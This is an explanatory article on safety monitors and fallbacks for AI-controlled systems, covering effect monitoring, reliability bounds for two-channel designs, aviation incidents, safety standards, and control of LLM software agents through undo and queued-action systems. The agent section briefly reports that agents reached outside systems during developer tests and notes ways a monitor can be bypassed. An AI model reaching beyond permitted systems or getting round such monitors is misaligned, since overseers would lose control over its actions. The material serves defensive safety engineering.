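Engineers can also measure inflow and outflow. The difference between them, added up over time, should match the change in water level, so flow meters provide a cross-check and remove the uncertainty about demand. A mechanical float switch that directly cuts off the supply is even more independent because it doesn't use the data network.

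Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar comparison for AI perception. The system would use its local model to predict what the sensors should detect next, and treat a large error as a "surprise" that needs a more careful explanation. For example, if a car ahead suddenly disappears from the sensor data, it may be behind a white truck that the sensors can't distinguish from a bright sky. The system could add a possible truck to its model, look for it, and change lanes as a precaution. They expect this approach to justify only modest confidence, so they still want a conventional backup.

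### Effects that nobody can undo

Accurate measurements don't help if the first measurable effect is the harm itself. Closing a valve can keep a tank from overflowing, but it can't return escaped gas to a vessel.

Suppose a fault releases toxic gas at 2 kg/s. The gas takes ten seconds to reach a detector, and an isolating valve then closes steadily over six seconds. In that time,

2 × 10 + 2 × 6 / 2 = 26 kg

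escapes. The total can stop growing but never shrink. If the surroundings can tolerate 50 kg, the monitor works. If even 1 kg could kill someone, the monitor acts too late.

Engineers can often prevent an irreversible effect by monitoring an earlier one. Pressure in a vessel might rise for several minutes before any gas escapes, so a pressure monitor can switch to a fallback while cooling can still bring the pressure down. This works only for releases that begin with a rise in pressure. If a pipe breaks without warning, the plant needs another barrier, such as a sealed building around it.

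A confidential file may leak without warning. Nothing has leaked until someone sends the file to an outsider, but the recipient may have copied it a moment later, and deleting the original message doesn't delete the copies.

Effect monitoring fails here because no state meets the timing condition. If the controller can send the file at any time, one command can take the system from any safe state to an unrecoverable one, so B is empty. Wheatman and colleagues' requirement that no single decision can cause total failure rules out such systems for the same reason. The designers have to remove the controller's ability to send the file, check the message before it leaves, or delay it until someone can check it.

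Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction about resilience, which they define as recovery or adaptation after a failure. They consider it an important strategy where some failures are acceptable, but not directly applicable where the harm is irreversible or extremely serious. The same technology might still detect near misses and provide early warnings.

### Software agents

A software agent built on a large language model can send emails, edit files and run programs on a user's behalf. The system it controls is a set of accounts and computers, where many actions are easy to reverse but others can't be undone.

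*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting such an agent act first and having a person judge the result afterwards. It argues that people often find it much easier to judge an outcome than to check the code that would produce it. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that correctness is hard to specify for general computer work, where a person may recognise a correct result only when they see it. The *GoEX* proposal resembles effect monitoring, except that a person replaces the automatic monitor.

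Patil and colleagues rely on two safeguards to make this acceptable. The first is the ability to undo actions. For example, the software can save a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. It can also group several actions and restore the earlier state if any of them fails. Saving earlier states uses memory and computing power, so the software may save only selected ones.

The other safeguard, damage confinement, limits what the agent can do when an action can't be undone. A user might let an agent read emails but not send them, because nobody can recall an email after a certain time. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user may accept the risk of an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but not want it to have access to a bank account. They also warn that feedback can arrive after other work already depends on the mistake.

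#### What an agent can roll back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own information from the state of the outside world. Software can always remove recent information from the agent's context, the text the model works from, but it can restore only part of the outside world because some actions have no remedy, or no practical one. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting the agent's information doesn't repair the changes the agent has made. If the software restores the files but leaves the context alone, the agent may keep relying on facts that are no longer true.

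Several newer systems prepare for recovery in advance, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM creates a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions and undoes them if a measure of severity shows that the system's condition has worsened. *POLAR* objects that people can check these recovery paths only after the actions have run.

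*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and reversing outside effects such as payments rarer still. Most of the surveyed systems don't record which later decisions depended on a bad piece of information, so even if someone discovers the error, the software has no way to identify what to repair.

#### Holding back the effects

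Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, combine undo with a check before any permanent effect. Their system works as follows:

1. It applies the agent's file changes to a separate copy of the workspace.
2. It holds outgoing messages and other outside actions in a queue.
3. It records which data influenced each change and message.
4. It checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy.
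5. If the task passes, the system makes the file changes permanent and releases the queued actions. Otherwise, it discards them.

Suppose an agent runs a cleanup command in a folder it has permission to change, and the system tries the command on a copy first. The command looks harmless but deletes many files in the copy, so the system can measure this effect while the real files are still intact. This is effect monitoring for file changes, but for messages it resembles output monitoring, since the check has to come before delivery.

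Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each included a dangerous action. Without protection, the agent completed all 45 dangerous actions. Test versions of existing defences stopped 14 in advance, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. This would support a success rate of at least 93.6%, at 95% confidence, only if the tasks were a random sample. Chen and colleagues instead built them around five types of risk that Cordon was designed to handle, so the result shows that Cordon works on those types but provides much less evidence about unfamiliar ones.

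The undo function restored the workspace in all 15 of its trials, taking a median of about 4 ms. Two standard restore commands from Git, a version-control program, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent's task couldn't continue in any of the trials. Adding a cleanup command allowed the task to continue in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failures involved file permissions that Git hadn't restored.

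When the experimenters approved every risky action, the checks and the wait for approval raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. When they rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with the system as without it.

Cordon can't undo a message after releasing it and can only keep a record and support attempts to limit the damage. Its guarantees cover only actions that pass through it, so an unsupported plugin could change something outside the copy or contact an outside service directly. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems during tests, so designers need evidence that an agent can't bypass the monitor.

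## What an assurance case must show

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For a learned controller with a safety bag, most of the argument is about the parts that must work when the network fails. Engineers don't have to prove that the network will never fail, but they may still need to know how often it does.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of assurance cases, from those that don't depend on the AI's own reliability to those that depend on it entirely. The less confidence the safety bag can provide by itself, the more the case must depend on the AI's reliability.

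### The evidence for each part

Winther and Fredriksen's three claims concern the monitor, the fallback and their protection from interference. A complete case also has to cover the network's failure rate and the bag's unnecessary interventions. For the water tank, the evidence might look like this:

| What engineers must show | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The network rarely causes a dangerous rise in level | Tests without the bag, on a fair sample of operating conditions | Retraining, or a new pattern of demand |
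| The monitor switches in time | Worst-case calculation, proof of the program, timing tests on the real computer | Higher supply pressure, a slower computer, a drifting gauge |
| The fallback can recover | Calculation of the recoverable set, tests that start at the switching boundary | A stiff valve, or one that closes more slowly |
| The network can't disable the monitor or the fallback | Separate computers or a hypervisor, tests that crash or overload the network | A new connection between them |
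| The bag rarely intervenes without need | Long tests in normal operation | A controller that runs closer to the boundary |

Engineers need statistics about the network to support the first row. They can support the next three largely by analysing simple, conventional parts, and they can combine the two kinds of evidence in one calculation.

### A channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses safety systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. The idea came from the difficulty of assessing the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults. It had to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it needs to act).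 The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to argue that its design has no faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel's design never causes a critical failure. Its hardware can still break, but engineers can account for that separately. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, so assessors estimate the probability that it isn't.

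Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. There are three possibilities:

1. If A works, the system is safe.
2. If A fails and B is perfect, B makes the system safe.
3. If A fails and B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails too.

Only the third case can cause an accident, so

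P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying is valid here because B either has a critical design fault or doesn't, and this doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B has such a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand.

On the tank, each refill is a demand, because something has to stop the inflow before the water reaches the rim. Channel A is the network, and channel B is the monitor, the switch and the fallback together. Suppose the network by itself would let the tank overflow on one refill in 1,000, and engineers estimate a 1% probability that the bag has a critical design fault. The probability of an overflow is then at most

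0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

per refill. With one refill a day, that is an average of one overflow in about 274 years.

The 1% has to cover all three parts of the bag. If the probability of a critical fault is 0.4% for the monitor, 0.1% for the switch and 0.5% for the fallback, the probability that at least one of them has a critical fault is at most 1%. The comparison with two channels also holds only if the network can't stop the bag from closing the valve. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for monitors of a continuously operating controller, with the controller's failure rate in place of p_A.

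### Why two failure probabilities don't simply multiply

Experiments have shown that separately developed programs don't fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail too. So if each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, an assurance case can't assume that both fail together on only one in a million.

Suppose 1% of refills coincide with a pressure surge. The network and an imperfect bag each fail on 10% of those refills and never on the rest, so each fails on one refill in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures during surges are independent, they fail together on

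0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all refills, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times the figure that simple multiplication gives. The correct formula adds a term for how strongly the two channels' difficulties coincide:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that each channel fails on a particular kind of demand. Here the covariance is 0.000099, almost the entire total. Engineers usually don't know this term and can't easily estimate it.

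The car monitor that Terrosi and colleagues simulated shows the limits of the "possibly perfect" result. Even at its best, the monitor missed about a quarter of the crashes, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound on the combined system's crash rate is no lower than the controller's own crash rate. The monitor did help, but only testing it together with the controller can show how much.

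### Estimating the two factors

Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to support a value of p_A as low as about one in 10,000 by testing under realistic conditions.

The evidence for p_B is of a different kind and includes a precise specification of the hazard, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a single failure. If the program fails any of the final tests, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the engineers have to replace the channel. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* suggests also using the operating experience of similar earlier systems as evidence. A company that had installed the same kind of bag on many tanks could use the records from those installations.

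Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. The 0.01 in the tank example is therefore an expert judgement that engineers can't check by counting failures.

The two estimates can also be wrong for the same reason. If the network floods a tank during testing because its designers misunderstood the hazard, the bag's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby reserve a probability C for such common causes and assume that the system certainly fails if one is present:

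P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates of the two factors, assuming no common cause. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001 for C, in line with a recommended limit for claims about common causes in British nuclear plants. The tank's bound then rises from 0.00001 to about 0.00002, or one overflow in 137 years. Lowering both P_A and P_B to 0.0001 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 0.00001 because of C.

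Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid assuming that the remaining beliefs about the two channels are independent. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 0.001 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.01, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.00001. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to dependent beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where they study a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

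### The risk of wrongful intervention

A safety bag can also cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. The controller's reliability offers no protection against this, because the monitor can make the mistake by itself. Littlewood and Rushby add the two risks together:

risk per year ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

The first half covers accidents that the bag fails to prevent. F_A is the number of dangerous failures by the controller per year, P_B1 is the probability that the bag has a fault that could make it miss one, and c₁ is the cost of an accident. The second half covers wrongful interventions. P_B2 is the probability that the bag has a fault that can cause them, F_B2 is the number per year if it does, and c₂ is the cost of each. M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which parts shared by the controller and the bag, such as a gauge, cause each kind of failure.

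Suppose an overflow costs €100,000. With one refill a day, the network alone would cause an average of 0.365 overflows a year, costing €36,500. The bag reduces this yearly cost to €365, ignoring failures in shared parts. If there is a 5% probability that the bag has a fault that closes the valve needlessly ten times a year, at €500 each time, that adds an expected €250 a year, so the bag is still clearly worthwhile. But if each needless closure cost as much as an overflow, the expected addition would be €50,000 a year, and the bag would cost more than it saves.

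#### A monitor that met its specification

American Airlines Flight 903 shows how dangerous a wrongful intervention can be. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft's monitoring system classed roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and a sign of a faulty data bus, the shared connection that carries data between the aircraft's systems. The aircraft really was rolling that fast and the bus was working, but the monitoring system reset the bus, and the main flight displays went blank for a while.

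The monitor did what its specification required, so proving its program correct would not have prevented the incident. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers must separately assess how well the monitored quantity indicates the real danger. They treat this as a question of reliability rather than perfection, because the indicator may work well in some situations and badly in others. The water level in the tank is a nearly perfect indicator of an overflow, while a car's distance to the nearest object is a much weaker indicator of a collision.

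#### Correct commands, empty tanks

Efforts to avoid false alarms can disable a monitor. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A control computer had issued the correct commands to transfer fuel, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An output monitor that checked only the commands would not have detected the problem.

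The aircraft also had a separate effect monitor that measured the fuel levels and gave a warning when they were too low. But the flight warning computer ignored this monitor unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had more sensor data. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

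Littlewood and Rushby think a better monitor would check how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. It could have raised the alarm much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the safety case, because faults often lie in the requirements for individual components. This supports effect monitoring, since a safety case usually describes conditions that the whole system must maintain, such as enough fuel in the right tanks.

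### What retraining changes

After retraining, the network is a new channel A, and engineers have to estimate p_A again. To show at 95% confidence that p_A is below 0.001, they need about 3,000 refills without a failure, which would take more than eight years at one refill a day. In practice, they would have to run most of these tests in simulation and show that the simulation is realistic.

If the network learns from new data every month, each version completes only about 30 refills. Without other evidence, 30 refills can only support a claim that the network's failure probability, p_A, is below about 0.1. Multiplying this by p_B = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.001, up from 0.00001. If the engineers take no credit for the network, they have to set p_A to 1, and the bound is 0.01.

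The last figure is the probability that the bag has any critical design fault, so it also limits the probability that such a fault will ever cause an overflow, even over thousands of refills. A 1% risk over the life of a tank may be acceptable if an overflow only wets the floor, but not if it could kill someone. Winther and Fredriksen's argument that the AI can keep changing therefore works best where the bag alone provides enough safety, or where a separate safety function backs it up.

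The estimate of p_B can remain valid after retraining if the switching boundary covers every possible valve command and the bag's other assumptions still hold. Engineers have to check any changes made alongside the retraining, such as a faster valve.

Retraining can also increase wrongful interventions. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger risky emergency action by the monitor. For example, if a car learned to merge into smaller gaps, its monitor could brake hard in front of other traffic. An assurance case for a new version of the controller therefore needs new evidence about these interventions, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

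### What the standards require

Aviation has the standard that most clearly distinguishes effects from commands. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) offered developers of unmanned aircraft guidance on giving aviation authorities evidence that runtime assurance keeps flight acceptably safe. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), allows the safety monitor to watch the unassured function, the function's effect on the larger system, or both.

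Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the revision, which they helped to draft, in *ASTM F3269*, and describe the two kinds of monitoring as the main variants of the architecture. One of their examples, a cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center, uses effect monitoring. Its monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it can't fly over populated places.

For every situation in which the unassured function may operate, the same paper requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable fallback, and a fallback that can keep the larger system safe. If either is missing, the designers have to develop it or forbid operation in that situation. For example, if the tank's valve can freeze, the operators need a second way to stop the inflow or must not use the network in frost.

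Nagarajan and colleagues also say that the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the same assurance level that the unassured function would need on its own. A safety bag for a flight-critical network therefore has to meet aviation's strictest level. The safety bag moves the burden of proof to simpler parts without making the requirement less strict.

In F3269-21, "shall" marks what a developer must do to comply, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks an option. Meeting the standard doesn't by itself certify an aircraft, but ASTM expects it to provide a way for complex functions to gain acceptance. One aim of the revision is to let developers upgrade those functions after certification with few further changes to the approval. The calculation with p_A and p_B suggests that if the original safety case took credit for the network's reliability, an upgrade needs new evidence of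 that reliability.

#### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and Ladkin's criticism

Outside aviation, the main document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Its scope covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The last category includes safety bags, but the scope doesn't distinguish between monitoring a controller's commands and monitoring their effects on the system.

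TR 5469 contains only guidance, but Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other organisations may treat such a document as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be. Its description of AI systems therefore matters, and Ladkin argues that this description doesn't fit learned controllers.

TR 5469 divides an AI system into a model, which contains the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software that engineers can often assure with existing methods. This division suits a program that uses a model to classify images. In adaptive control, however, a neural network can itself send commands to the actuators. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's architecture doesn't apply to such controllers and that the report doesn't adequately address their safety.

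Ladkin's criticism matters less for a safety bag than for attempts to assure the network, because the bag doesn't depend on the network's internal organisation. But he also writes that any safety functions must go between the adaptive controller and the actuators. Winther and Fredriksen's design is a counterexample, because its monitor uses the measured state to choose a controller before either controller issues a command. Both arrangements must keep the rejected controller's commands from reaching the actuators.

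#### Standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, which will go beyond guidance. They registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and DIN, the German standards body, still listed its version as a project in May 2026. According to DIN's entry, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect systems with AI. Developers are supposed to use it together with existing functional safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the second part as guidance. Neither part's published scope specifies whether a monitor should watch commands or effects.

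BSI's version of the proposal for TS 22440 justifies the new work on the grounds that the existing general standards for functional safety "do not comprehensively address requirements for AI safety-critical systems". IEC 61508 is the best known of these standards. In 2024, Ladkin was still citing its second edition, from 2010. IEC is preparing a third edition, but it is unclear when it will appear and whether it will specify what a diverse monitor should measure.

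Until such requirements exist, developers have to build much of the argument themselves. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that AI development differs too much from the methods in conventional safety standards to comply with them in the usual way. Developers therefore need other safety arguments that still meet the standards' principles. The IET also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.
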